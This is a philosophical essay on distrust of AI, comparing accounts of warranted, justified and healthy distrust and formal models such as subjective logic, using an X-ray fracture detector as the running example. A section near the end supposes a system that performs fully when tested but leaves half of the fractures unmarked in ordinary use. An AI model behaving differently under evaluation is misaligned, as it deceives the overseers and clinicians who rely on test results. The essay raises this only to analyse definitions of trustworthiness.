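People can have reason for distrust even when the model works as it should and the developer is honest. Paaßen and colleagues describe a scoring system that estimates a person's risk of many illnesses and that independent agencies have certified as meeting many requirements. A health insurance company then uses it to raise a customer's premium or refuse her cover. Paaßen and colleagues say that she would probably distrust the system and that she may be justified.

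Suppose the score accurately puts her chance of serious illness in the next ten years at 30%, three times the average. If her doctor had the score, he could offer her earlier screening, but the insurer uses it to double her premium. The score and the certificate are the same in both cases, but she has reason to welcome the doctor's use of the score and to be wary of the insurer's. A more accurate score wouldn't help her with the insurer, because it would only let the company identify expensive customers more reliably.

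Paaßen and colleagues give three possible grounds for her distrust. One is that the company would make money by overestimating risks. They think this could justify distrust even if the company doesn't overcharge anyone, which is right if distrust can be mere suspicion. An independent comparison of premiums with the actual cost of claims could remove much of that suspicion, but a test of the model's accuracy could not.

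Another ground for distrust is that she knows too little about how the system arrives at her score. This is partly a technical matter, and a certificate might cover it, since explainability is among the most common requirements for trustworthy AI. But an auditor may understand the system well while the customer, who has to decide whether to dispute her premium, does not.

The remaining objection is that a machine should never make such important decisions. It is doubtful whether this is a reason for distrust, because she could believe that the system and the company will do exactly what they have announced and object to that. Her objection becomes distrust if she thinks the company owes its customers fair treatment and suspects they won't get it.

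Certification could also cover how a model is used. A regulator might, for example, certify a scoring system only on condition that no insurer uses it to set premiums. That would remove much of the customer's reason for distrust if someone enforced the condition. But because the certification would depend on how the system is used, the customer would need evidence about the company's conduct.

Paaßen and colleagues therefore propose the term "healthy distrust" for a careful or negative stance towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. It involves both reasoning and a feeling that something isn't right. They call it healthy because it can be appropriate, and even desirable, when the use of AI conflicts with people's interests or autonomy.

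They also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. People take a risk when possible harm follows from their own decision, and face a danger when it comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the score, while its customers face a danger. Luhmann thought that trust makes sense only where there is a risk in this sense, so asking the customers to trust the system would be pointless.

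D'Cruz suggests that distrust is essentially defensive. If so, people can probably distrust an AI system they never chose, even if they can't trust it, because they can still be on their guard against it. But they often can't act on their distrust. Paaßen and colleagues note that workplace rules or the need to apply for welfare may force people to accept results they distrust.

Their emphasis on use fits the insurer better than the hospital. They hold that distrust concerns a person's stance towards a use and is not a property of the system. C's reason for distrust is a weakness of the model, which would be the same at any hospital that used it on children, though one could still say that he distrusts that use. The customer's distrust comes from what one company may do with a model that works.

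### Distrust for the wrong reasons

Paaßen and colleagues concede that healthy distrust could lead people to use AI too little, especially since it includes hesitation that comes before any reasoning. They think the delay is often worthwhile, given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Those cases are a good reason to be cautious about the insurer, but a weaker reason to refuse a well-tested system that finds fractures in adults, because patients are worse off for the delay.

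In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca examine mistakes of this kind. They consider whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person has good reasons. They accept only two of the eight possible combinations: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons.

In one of their cases, a sound, approved system gives a single dangerous recommendation that is far outside the norm. The user is right not to follow the recommendation, but would be wrong to disregard the system altogether. In another, an antisemitic user distrusts a sound system because he believes that the Jewish head of the company behind it belongs to a world conspiracy. They also imagine a user who distrusts a bad system, but only because of an unfounded belief that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal.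 He avoids harm by luck, and would presumably reject a good system on the same grounds.

Their example of justified distrust is a patient from an ethnic minority who knows that the developers trained a diagnostic system only on data from other populations. Her distrust is justified even if the system has never misdiagnosed her. C's distrust would likewise have been reasonable before he saw any missed fractures, if he had known that the training images contained no children.

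Starke and Ienca say that misplaced distrust can do serious harm, such as the loss of an accurate diagnostic tool. The harm falls mainly on the person who distrusts the system. A patient who distrusts a competent doctor because the doctor is Black also wrongs the doctor. Starke and Ienca assume that AI can't yet be harmed, and if so, nobody wrongs a machine by distrusting it. The agent-only view is right that distrusting people and distrusting machines differ in this way, but distrust of a machine is just as open to error.

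The conspiracy theorist's belief would be poor evidence about the software even if it were true. A company's dishonesty gives people reason to doubt its accuracy figures, but independent tests could still show that the software works. The insurer would make the reverse mistake if it answered a complaint about premiums by producing the model's certificate. The table lists four possible objects of distrust, with the evidence that bears on each and the evidence that leaves the matter open.

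| Object | Example of a suspicion | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The software misses fractures in children | Results on children's films with known answers; the range of patients in the training data; its record with the hospital's own X-ray machine | The developer's reputation |
| Developer | The company overstates the software's accuracy | How it ran its tests; whether outsiders get the same results; whether it has disclosed past failures | One wrong output |
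| Deployer | The insurer overcharges customers with high scores | Premiums compared with the cost of claims; what the insurer gains from high scores; its past treatment of customers | A certificate of the model's accuracy |
| Use | Setting premiums by health score treats sick people unfairly | Who gains and who loses; whether customers can refuse or appeal; what happens to them after a wrong score | The honesty of the developer |

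## Warranted distrust defined by a contract and its cause

Jacovi and colleagues call distrust warranted only if the system's own failings cause it. Clinician C distrusts the X-ray system with children, and tests on children's films can show whether he is right about it, but not why he distrusts it. He may have noticed the missed fractures, or he may just dislike the software's cluttered screens and happen to be right, in which case his distrust isn't warranted.

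### The definition clause by clause

Their formal definition of distrust involves a person H, a model M and a contract. H distrusts M to keep the contract if H perceives that M is not trustworthy to the contract, and therefore does not accept being vulnerable to M's actions. The distrust is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

The contract has to be explicit. For C it might be that the system marks every visible fracture in a child. Hardly any system could keep this contract. A more realistic one would set a rate, such as nineteen fractures in twenty. The X-ray system catches only half of children's fractures, so it can't keep that contract either, but it would be trustworthy to a contract that required two in five. Two clinicians with different contracts in mind can therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it deserves distrust.

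H only has to perceive M as not trustworthy, and may be mistaken. The word "therefore" makes this perception the reason for H's refusal, much as Tallant added a reason to Hawley's definition.

Distrust, like trust, also requires a risk. Jacovi and colleagues describe distrust as an attempt to mitigate risk, which C can do by leaving the system off or by having a radiologist read the film as well. A student who runs the system on old films for practice may think it useless, but this is not distrust because no patient depends on the result.

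### Belief, disbelief and neither

Let p stand for "the system keeps the contract", ¬ for "not", and Bel(p) for "the clinician believes that p". The three clinicians are in different states:

- A: Bel(p)
- B: ¬Bel(p) and ¬Bel(¬p)
- C: Bel(¬p)

Neither B nor C believes p (¬Bel(p)), but only C believes that p is false (Bel(¬p)). Jacovi and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that distrust includes a belief, whereas the absence of trust is a lack of belief.

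Belief alone doesn't settle whether someone trusts or distrusts a system, since both definitions also mention vulnerability. Combining the two conditions gives six cases.

| Belief | Accepts vulnerability | Does not accept vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Bel(p) | Trust | Neither, if she leaves the system off to save money |
| Neither belief | Neither, if she follows its marks out of habit | Neither, if she rereads each film out of ignorance |
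| Bel(¬p) | Not distrust, by the definition | Distrust, if the belief is the reason |

The symbols leave out how strong a belief is and how much evidence supports it, which takes numbers to express.

### "May not", "will fail" and "not trustworthy"

Jacovi and colleagues describe the belief involved in distrust in three ways without noting the differences. In an informal definition adapted from Tallant, the distrustful person believes that the other party "may not" act in her best interest. If this means only that failure is possible, it can't separate distrust from trust, because they say a person who trusts must also see that the bad outcome could happen. A, for example, trusts the system and believes that it may fail. So "may not" has to mean suspicion, like "reservations" in Tallant's definition. Otherwise, B would count as distrusting the system merely because she knows too little about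 it.

They then call distrust "trust in the negative scenario", which suggests a belief that the system will fail. Miller (2022), one of the four authors, later restates the definition in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, where the distrustful person believes the machine "will fail" to uphold the contract.

Whether C believes this depends on how many films the contract covers. He should still expect the system to be right about the next child, since most children's films show no fracture. But if twenty children with fractures come to the hospital in a year, the chance that the system catches all twenty is less than one in a million, so C can be almost certain that the system will break a contract covering the whole year.

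The formal definition avoids this problem because it concerns what the model is capable of. C can perceive that the system isn't capable of reliably finding fractures in children and still expect a correct answer on the next film. However, the formal wording doesn't fit someone who suspects that a system is poor but hasn't made up her mind. The "may not" wording covers her, provided it means suspicion.

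### Testing what causes distrust

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate unwarranted trust with a user who trusts a model because it has a high-quality interface. Good interfaces and good models often occur together, since a developer with a large budget can afford both, but the interface doesn't improve the predictions. If someone made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust the model as much as before. They cite a case from Ghassemi and co-authors in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

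In one proposed test of warranted trust, a researcher measures a person's trust in a model, changes how trustworthy the model really is, and measures the trust again. The researcher could handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with an oracle. The more the trust changes, the more of it is warranted. The proposal doesn't include a version for distrust, but one is easy to construct. A researcher could repair a system that someone distrusts and see whether the distrust falls.

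Suppose C and a colleague, D, both rate how much they distrust the system on children's X-rays at 8 out of 10. D hasn't noticed any missed fractures but hates the cluttered screens. Each of them then reads forty new children's X-rays with each of three altered versions of the system and learns the correct answer after every X-ray. Nobody tells them what has changed, because hearing about a repair might reassure them even if it hadn't worked. The scores are invented.

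| Version | C's distrust | D's distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original interface | 8 | 8 |
| Repaired model, original interface | 3 | 8 |
| Original model, new interface | 8 | 3 |
| Repaired model, new interface | 3 | 3 |

C's distrust falls by five points when the developers repair the model and stays the same when they change only the interface, so it is largely warranted. D's distrust is unwarranted because it changes with the interface and not with the repair.

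Researchers need to test the version with both changes because some people have two reasons for their distrust. Suppose someone had seen the missed fractures and also hated the screens. Her distrust might stay at 8 after either change alone and drop to 3 only after both. If researchers only repaired the model, they would wrongly conclude that its failures had nothing to do with her distrust.

C's remaining three points are harder to interpret. He may be wary of all new software, or he may remember the missed fractures so vividly that forty good films can't fully reassure him, in which case real failures caused this part of his distrust too. If clinicians who have only used the repaired version also score about 3, the old failures probably don't explain his remaining distrust.

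Miller describes experiments along these lines for testing explanations. In one design, each participant tries two systems of different quality. Researchers can create this difference by adding random noise to one system. The participant then chooses which system to rely on for each task, without seeing either one's answer. In another design, each participant tries one system and chooses between relying on it and doing the task unaided. Participants need something to lose, such as a bonus for good results. Miller wants researchers to record these choices as well as ratings, because people's ratings of their trust don't always match what they do.

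He also reports a score from Schmidt and Biessmann that uses mutual information, I, a measure of how much one set of answers reveals about another:

T = I(person's answers; model's answers) / I(person's answers; correct answers)

A score above 1 is meant to indicate unwarranted trust, and a score below 1 unwarranted distrust. Miller objects that the score measures agreement rather than reliance, but a more basic problem is that it can misclassify clinicians. Suppose half of the films show a fracture, and the model is right on 90% of the films with a fracture and 90% of those without. Its answers then share about 0.53 bits of information with the correct ones, out of a maximum of 1. A clinician who gets every film right scores 0.53, which would indicate unwarranted distrust, although she departs from the model only where it is wrong. A clinician who always gives the opposite of the model's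 answer scores about 1.9, which would indicate unwarranted trust, because opposite answers share as much information as identical ones.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) studied lay users and a model's limitations. Participants' trust fell over the fifteen examples they saw, but the effect was no longer significant once the analysis included the experimental manipulation. The researchers also tried to relate trust to indicators of the model's actual trustworthiness, but they couldn't fit those statistical models reliably and did not report the results. Without that comparison, a fall in trust could reflect the model's mistakes or participants' fatigue.

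### Correct, justified and warranted distrust

D is right that the system is bad with children. One could call D's distrust correct but unwarranted. Miller's table classes any distrust of an untrustworthy machine as "warranted distrust", which would include D's. But he adds that the machine's trustworthiness has to cause the attitude and that a coincidental match is not enough, so the table, read alone, counts too many cases as warranted.

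Other definitions require only the match. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, find no agreed definition of appropriate trust, but note that researchers often link it to a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. By that standard, nothing is wrong with D's attitude.

D's attitude leads to mistakes when the system changes. If the developers tidy the screens without repairing the model, D will begin to accept the model's errors. If they repair the model but leave the screens alone, D will go on rejecting a good system. C would respond sensibly in both cases.

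Distrust can also be justified, meaning that the person has good reasons for it, without being correct. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust lists being justified as one of several senses of "warranted", and in this sense trust can be warranted even though the other party is not trustworthy. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) describe the reverse case, in which a jokester surrounds a perfectly trustworthy person with misleading evidence, so that nobody ought to trust that person. A competitor could do the same to a sound X-ray system by circulating faked X-rays of fractures it had supposedly missed. Clinicians who saw them would have good reason to distrust the system, but no fault in the system would have caused their distrust.

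A more ordinary case is harder for the causal definition to classify. Clinician E has never seen the system fail, but she distrusts it because she knows the developers trained it without images of children. Starke and Ienca would presumably count her distrust as justified, as they do for the patient whose population is missing from a system's training data. The gap in the training data causes both the system's failures and E's distrust, just as a large budget can produce both a good model and a good interface. If someone secretly replaced the model with an oracle, E would still distrust it until she saw its results, which suggests her distrust is unwarranted. But her distrust would fall if the developers retrained the model with images of children and announced it, and this suggests it is warranted.

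Jacovi and colleagues require only that some manipulation of the model's capability could change the person's attitude, so they can count E's distrust as warranted. But this requirement is so loose that D's distrust might be warranted too, if repairing the model brought in money that the developers spent on better screens. E's distrust differs from D's because a gap in the training data, unlike a cluttered screen, is evidence of what a model can do. The definition therefore needs a condition about evidence as well as one about causes.

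| Clinician | Reason for distrust | Correct? | Justified? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Saw the system miss fractures in children | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Dislikes the screens | Yes | No | No |
| E | Knows that the training data contained no children | Yes | Yes | Depends on how one changes the model |
| One who saw faked films | Believes that a sound system misses fractures | No | Yes | No |

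Distrust can be reasonable and still be "unwarranted" in this technical sense. The insurance customer whom Paaßen and colleagues describe may have excellent reasons to distrust the insurer's use of an accurate health score. If the contract is only that the score be accurate, the model meets it, and her distrust can't be warranted. She could name a different contract, such as fair treatment of customers, but then her distrust would mainly concern the company. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the people behind a model out of their account, and consider it ill-defined to ask whether such trust is warranted.

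### Reasoning and results as grounds for distrust

Jacovi and colleagues say that warranted trust can come from evidence about a model's reasoning (intrinsic trust) or its behaviour (extrinsic trust). Each kind has a counterpart for distrust, which they don't develop.

A person gains intrinsic trust when she understands how the model reaches its decisions and this matches her prior ideas of how it should. One of their examples is the idea that a model should not base a decision on the number of commas in a text. Intrinsic distrust would arise when she understands the model's reasoning and finds that it conflicts with what she thinks is relevant. Suppose an explanation shows that the X-ray system ignores any line near the end of a bone. A radiologist knows that children often break bones there, so she has a reason to distrust the system before it has missed a fracture.

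A patient who looked at the same explanation might learn nothing from it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning would look like can't gain intrinsic trust, even in a very simple model, and the same must hold for intrinsic distrust. A radiologist may also find the system's reasoning absurd although it works, for example if it detects fractures from a bone texture that radiologists have never used. An explanation may also misdescribe the model, and then the radiologist distrusts a process the model didn't use.

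Extrinsic trust rests on the kinds of evidence B needs, such as test results or an expert's opinion, and these can also be grounds for distrust. If C, who saw the system fail in use, warns B, she can come to distrust it without seeing a failure herself. Whether she should believe him is a question about trust between people.

Extrinsic trust is warranted only if the evaluation is itself trustworthy, so that only a capable system can pass it. Warranted extrinsic distrust requires an evaluation that only an incapable system would fail. An evaluation can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a system that is excellent on ordinary films would fail a test made up of blurred films that no radiologist could read. An apparent miss could also be a labelling error, or it could date from before an update.

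The number of failures a person needs to see before distrust is warranted depends on the contract. If the contract is to mark every visible fracture, one confirmed miss shows that the system doesn't do so, although no run of successes could prove that it does. If the contract is to catch nineteen fractures in twenty, a single miss shows very little. C would need to see several misses among a modest number of fractures before he could reasonably conclude that the system can't keep the contract.

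### Explanations that lower trust

Developers often add explanations to an AI system hoping people will trust it more. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations should instead make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy system, or increase distrust of an untrustworthy one, always in relation to a stated contract. An accurate explanation may therefore lead a user who understands it to distrust the system.

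This could partly explain the mixed results in a review by Kastner and co-authors, which Peters and Visser (2023) report in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*. Some studies in the review found that explanations raised trust, while others found that they lowered it or had no effect. One possible reason is that explanations reveal problems that users would otherwise have missed. Peters and Visser mention the paper that introduced LIME, an early method for explaining predictions. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation exposes a wrong causal relation behind a decision, yet the paper presents explanations in general as a way to get people to trust machine learning.

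Miller criticises studies that treat any rise in trust as a success. If one kind of explanation produces more trust than another, the result means little unless the researchers know how trustworthy the model is. If the model is poor, the better explanation should lower trust.

An explanation can also lower trust in a model for some cases and raise it for others. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it does much better on some kinds of case than on others. For example, if half the patients are adults and half are children, it might be right for 90% of the adults and 10% of the children. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but clinicians can now use it for adults and disregard it for children. This is why Jacovi and colleagues think warranted distrust lets people benefit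 from imperfect AI.

Methods other than explanations can also achieve this. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, discuss "trust dampening", which de Visser and co-authors proposed for teams of people and robots. It includes showing people examples of a system's failures, its performance history, or information about its limitations. Visser and colleagues argue that lowering trust in general would reduce correct reliance as well as incorrect reliance, so people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on the system. Six films of fractures that the system missed in children help C more than a warning that it sometimes makes mistakes.

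### People who have no choice

Applying the definitions to cases that Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss raises two further difficulties. One also arose for Hawley's definition in the case of Elizabeth, who relied on a delivery company she expected to be late. If C is alone on a night shift, can't read a child's film himself and acts on the system's answer, he seems to accept vulnerability to the system, so he doesn't meet the condition for distrust. This is the bottom-left case in the table of beliefs.

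The formal definition has "if" where Miller's restatement has "if and only if". Taken strictly, the "if" version gives only a sufficient condition for distrusting a system, so it doesn't imply that C has stopped distrusting it. But this also makes the definition of little use for determining whether C distrusts the system.

A better defence is that being vulnerable differs from accepting vulnerability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who trusts others must be content to let them have some discretionary power, and those who monitor and constrain others may rely on them without trusting them. C is exposed to the system's errors but isn't content to be, so on this reading he hasn't accepted vulnerability and does distrust the system.

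That interpretation covers cases of pure compulsion but not cases where someone willingly takes a risk. Suppose C could send the child to another hospital, but the journey is dangerous, and he decides that relying on the system is the better risk. He accepts that risk in every ordinary sense and still thinks the system is bad. As in Elizabeth's case, it is simpler to require only a tendency to withhold reliance or take precautions. C shows this tendency if he splints the child's wrist even though the system has marked no fracture.

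The problem also affects the causal test when researchers measure only reliance. Singh and Mayer note in *Trust and AI* that people may rely on a technology because they have no viable alternative, and that reliance doesn't show why they take the risk. If C has to use the system before and after the repair, his behaviour may stay the same even though his distrust falls from 8 to 3.

### Models that can keep a contract but don't

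The other difficulty comes from defining trustworthiness as capability. Suppose the X-ray system can detect faint fractures in children and marks them all whenever an examiner tests it. In ordinary use it leaves half of them unmarked, because its training rewarded it for raising few alarms. The system is capable of keeping the contract, so it is trustworthy by this definition. C's distrust would then be unwarranted, since there is no lack of trustworthiness to cause it. The problem requires only a difference between what a system can do and what it does, whether or not software literally chooses anything.

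This result would not hold for trust between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trustworthy person as both competent and willing, so a lawyer who could win a case but doesn't bother to prepare is not trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues agree that trust between people involves intent as well as capability. They leave intent out for AI because, in their view, a machine has none and the developer's intent is reflected in what the model can do.

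They could therefore reply that a system that leaves fractures unmarked in ordinary use is not capable of marking them in ordinary use. That reply gives the right verdict, but it makes "capable" mean little more than "disposed". An engineer might correct the system by changing one setting, without improving its ability to detect anything. If C's distrust then fell, that should count as evidence that the distrust had been warranted, but it does so only if the setting was part of the system's trustworthiness.

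Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They hold that an AI system has obligations because it has a function, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. They imagine a cancer-detecting system whose design makes it crash whenever it encounters a common kind of tumour. It works as designed, but it is less trustworthy than a system without this feature. The X-ray system that leaves fractures unmarked is similar, because its function is to find fractures, regardless of what its training rewarded.

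Judging a system by its function also raises problems. The philosopher J. Adam Carter objects that YouTube's recommender system could fulfil its function of keeping people watching while promoting conspiracy theories, and would then count as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy only when it comes to keeping people watching. They also hold that a system must fulfil its function only in normal conditions. If an unfamiliar X-ray machine counts as an abnormal condition, a system that fails on that machine's films violates no obligation, although C would have every reason to distrust it on those films.

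Contracts deal with both cases more easily, since people can name the behaviour they expect and the context. It is therefore better to keep the contract and redefine trustworthiness, so that a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is both able and disposed to keep it. Distrust would be warranted if the model's lack of ability or disposition caused it. To test for this, researchers would have to observe the system in ordinary use, because the X-ray system that marks every fracture for an examiner would appear to have no fault.

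## Representing distrust and ignorance with different numbers

One way to record people's attitudes to an AI system is to ask how likely it is to get the next case right. Suppose the hospital asks clinicians B and C how likely the X-ray system is to mark the next fracture in a child. B has no evidence and guesses 50%. C has watched the system miss fifty of a hundred children's fractures, so he also says 50%. B is in the neutral state and C distrusts the system, but the hospital has recorded the same number for both.

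The hospital can't solve this by choosing a cut-off below which an answer counts as distrust, because any cut-off puts B and C on the same side. The number is also a poor predictor of how their views will change. If the system marks the next ten fractures, B should become much more confident, while C should hardly change his mind.

Probability theory can describe the difference by using a curve for each clinician instead of a single probability. The curve shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given what that clinician has seen. B's curve would be flat, and C's would have a narrow peak at 50%. Both would average 50%, the number the hospital wrote down.

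### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, describes a system called subjective logic that keeps the missing information. An opinion about a proposition consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Someone who has seen r successes and s failures has this opinion about whether the next trial will succeed:

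- b = r / (r + s + 2)
- d = s / (r + s + 2)
- u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a fixed weight given to ignorance. When there is no evidence, ignorance makes up the whole opinion, and its share shrinks as r and s grow.

The formula P = b + a × u converts an opinion into a probability, where a is the base rate, the probability of the proposition before any evidence. *Belief Calculus* notes that Jøsang originally called a the "relative atomicity", but Jøsang (2016) calls it the base rate in *Subjective Logic*. The table uses a base rate of one half.

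| Evidence | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 fractures marked, 8 missed | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50 fractures marked, 50 missed | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

B has the first opinion and C has the third. If the system then marks ten fractures in a row, B's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.92, but C's rises from 0.5 to only 0.54.

In everyday speech both clinicians are "uncertain" about the next fracture, B because she has no evidence and C because his evidence is evenly divided. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) calls a lack of evidence "vacuity" and conflicting evidence "dissonance". The number u measures only vacuity.

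The base rate can also represent a presumption, the default that B needs while patients are waiting. If B adopts a presumption of distrust, she might set the base rate at 0.1. Her probability is then 0.1, low enough that she would reread every film, but her disbelief is still zero. The same base rate would lower C's probability only from 0.5 to 0.49.

Subjective logic contains no more information than beta distributions, a standard family of curves in statistics. Jøsang gives a formula that converts any opinion with some uncertainty into exactly one beta distribution, and back again. The advantage of subjective logic is that a reader can see at a glance how much of an opinion rests on evidence.

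He also uses a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg to argue that people treat known and unknown odds differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite.

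In subjective logic, red and black both have a probability of one third, but the uncertainty is zero for red and two thirds for black. Jøsang ranks the less uncertain opinion higher when the probabilities are equal, which fits both choices. This ranking is less convincing for AI systems, because it puts a system that C knows misses half of children's fractures above one that B has never seen and that might be excellent. Someone who has to bet once may reasonably prefer known odds, but a hospital can test the unknown system before deciding.

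### Advice from a distrusted source

Subjective logic also has a rule for taking advice. In Jøsang's example, a judge hears three witnesses who are each nearly sure that a claim is true and hold the opinion (0.9, 0, 0.1). The judge multiplies each witness's belief and disbelief by her belief that the witness is reliable, and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

| Witness | Judge's opinion of the witness | Her opinion of the claim after hearing only this witness |
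|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.81, 0, 0.19) |
| Distrusted | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Little known | (0.1, 0, 0.9) | (0.09, 0, 0.91) |

The judge learns nothing from the distrusted witness and almost nothing from the third witness, whom she barely knows. If she knew nothing at all about the third witness, the two results would be identical. The rule therefore doesn't carry the distinction between distrust and ignorance over from her opinion of the witness to her opinion of the claim.

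Jøsang treats a distrusted adviser as someone who doesn't know the answer, but he acknowledges that other interpretations are possible. For example, a judge who thought a witness was lying might take the testimony as evidence for the opposite. Jøsang's rule is still in use, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the same formula.

Following the rule would waste information from the X-ray system. Suppose one in ten children's films shows a fracture, and the system marks half of those films and no others. If C ignored the system, he would put the chance of a fracture at 10% for every film. But a marked film certainly shows a fracture, and the chance for an unmarked film falls to about 5%. C can use both facts while still distrusting the system to find every fracture.

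### Marsh and Dibben's scale

*Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust* (Marsh and Dibben, 2005) separates distrust from ignorance with a single number that can be negative. Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist, explains the scale in *Can We See It?*, a chapter of his 2021 eCampusOntario textbook. It runs from −1 to +1, with distrust below zero and trust above it. Zero means that a person lacks the information to judge either way. Marsh first used a scale from 0 to 1 but found that it had no place for distrust, which he does not regard as a small amount of trust.

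People may trust a party, but not enough to act on that trust. Marsh therefore adds a cooperation threshold, above which a person is willing to cooperate. He and Dibben call trust values between zero and the threshold "untrust". For example, Marsh's partner trusts him in general and would let him cook dinner, but not operate on her brain.

They use "mistrust" for a mistaken decision to trust or to distrust. In this sense, someone who trusts a thief to post a letter mistrusts the thief, and someone who distrusts an honest man because of his nice teeth mistrusts the honest man. Mistrust can therefore occur anywhere on the scale. In ordinary usage, however, "mistrust" means nearly the same as "distrust".

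eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, the next chapter of Marsh's textbook, gives formulas for how much trust a person has in a situation and how much she needs:

- trust in the situation = utility × importance × estimated general trust
- cooperation threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

Suppose, with invented values, that the X-ray system's utility is 0.9, the importance 0.8, the perceived risk 0.3 and the perceived competence 0.6. The threshold is then 0.4. C would presumably rate the system's competence with children lower, but that would only raise the threshold, and his trust is already below it.

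| Clinician | General trust | Trust in the situation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.58 | Trust |
| B, placed at zero | 0 | 0 | Neither trust nor distrust |
| B, with a trusting disposition | 0.5 | 0.36 | Untrust |
| C, with children | −0.5 | −0.36 | Distrust |

B appears twice because Marsh treats her differently in the two chapters. In the first, she belongs at zero. In the second, a person with no other information starts from "basic trust", a general disposition that comes from all her past experience. Zero is the better place for her, because basic trust would make her position depend on her temperament. If she were suspicious enough by nature, she might count as distrusting a system she had never seen.

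But zero can also result from mixed evidence. Marsh suggests that a person might estimate general trust by averaging past experiences. If C scored each marked fracture as +0.5 and each missed one as −0.5, his hundred fractures would average zero, the same value as B's. His average would be negative, indicating distrust, only if misses counted for more than successes. For example, scores of +0.2 and −0.8 would average −0.3. Marsh says that trust generally grows slowly and falls fast, but he doesn't specify the amounts. So B and a C who already distrusts the system get different numbers on his scale, but ignorance and a long mixed record can get the same one.

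Another odd consequence of the threshold formula is that importance cancels out when a person compares the trust she has with the trust she needs, because it multiplies both. A clinician is therefore no harder to satisfy when a film is more important, unless she also sees it as riskier.

### Confirming and refuting a contract

One confirmed miss refutes a contract to mark every visible fracture, whereas successes can only limit how often the system is likely to fail.

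If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would occur less than one time in twenty. In statistical terms, 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

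The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the chance of failure is the same in each, and that the testers notice every failure. They must also choose the number of trials in advance and count every result. The bound applies to future patients only if they resemble those in the test and nobody has changed the system.

These assumptions are easy to overlook. Suppose the system handles 300 X-rays of children without an error, but only 30 of them show a fracture. It could only have missed a fracture in those 30, so the bound on its miss rate is about 10%. Or suppose it marks 300 fractures out of 300, but only fifteen are in children. The bound for children is then about 18%, because it is based on only those fifteen fractures.

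If a contract allows exceptions, a failure is weaker evidence that the system violates it. Suppose the contract requires the system to mark at least nineteen fractures in twenty. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 fractures without a miss. A system that only just met the contract would miss three or more of ten fractures about 1% of the time, so three misses in ten would be strong evidence that the system doesn't meet it. If the system misses half of all fractures, C has about a 94% chance of getting this evidence within ten fractures. But if it marks 93%, C could need hundreds of fractures to show that it falls short.

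Subjective logic has no such asymmetry built in, because its formulas treat successes and failures alike. After 300 successes the opinion is (0.993, 0, 0.007), and one miss changes it only to (0.990, 0.003, 0.007). So small a change is reasonable if the proposition is that the system will mark the next fracture, but if the proposition is that it marks every fracture, a confirmed miss should raise disbelief to 1.

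C's opinion of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) understates his case against the system because it concerns only the next fracture. His disbelief in the proposition that the system can mark nineteen in twenty fractures should be close to 1, because a system that good would practically never miss fifty in a hundred. B's opinion about either proposition is still (0, 0, 1).

### Motives, stakes and disbelief

Neither model represents why a system fails. Suppose one system is honestly built but weak, and another's developer deliberately made it overlook expensive cases. If each marked two fractures in ten, both would produce the opinion (0.17, 0.67, 0.17). But the dishonest developer could make the failures stop during a test, so 300 clean trials would be much weaker evidence about that system. For Marsh and Dibben, distrust includes expecting the other party to act against one's interests, but a score of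 −0.36 doesn't show whether C expects malice or incompetence.

Subjective logic also leaves out the stakes. C's opinion is the same whether a student is practising on old films or a child is waiting for treatment. Marsh's formulas include risk and utility, but with subjective logic a clinician has to weigh the harms separately. If a missed fracture does fifty times as much harm as an unnecessary second reading, she should ask for a second reading whenever the chance of a miss is above 2%, so she might ask for one even when she thinks well of the system.

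High disbelief alone isn't distrust. Hawley's disbelief that her colleagues will buy her champagne may be close to 1, but she doesn't distrust them. Calling disbelief (d) "distrust" makes sense only if the proposition is that the system will do something it ought to do, and its failure to do so would be a threat.

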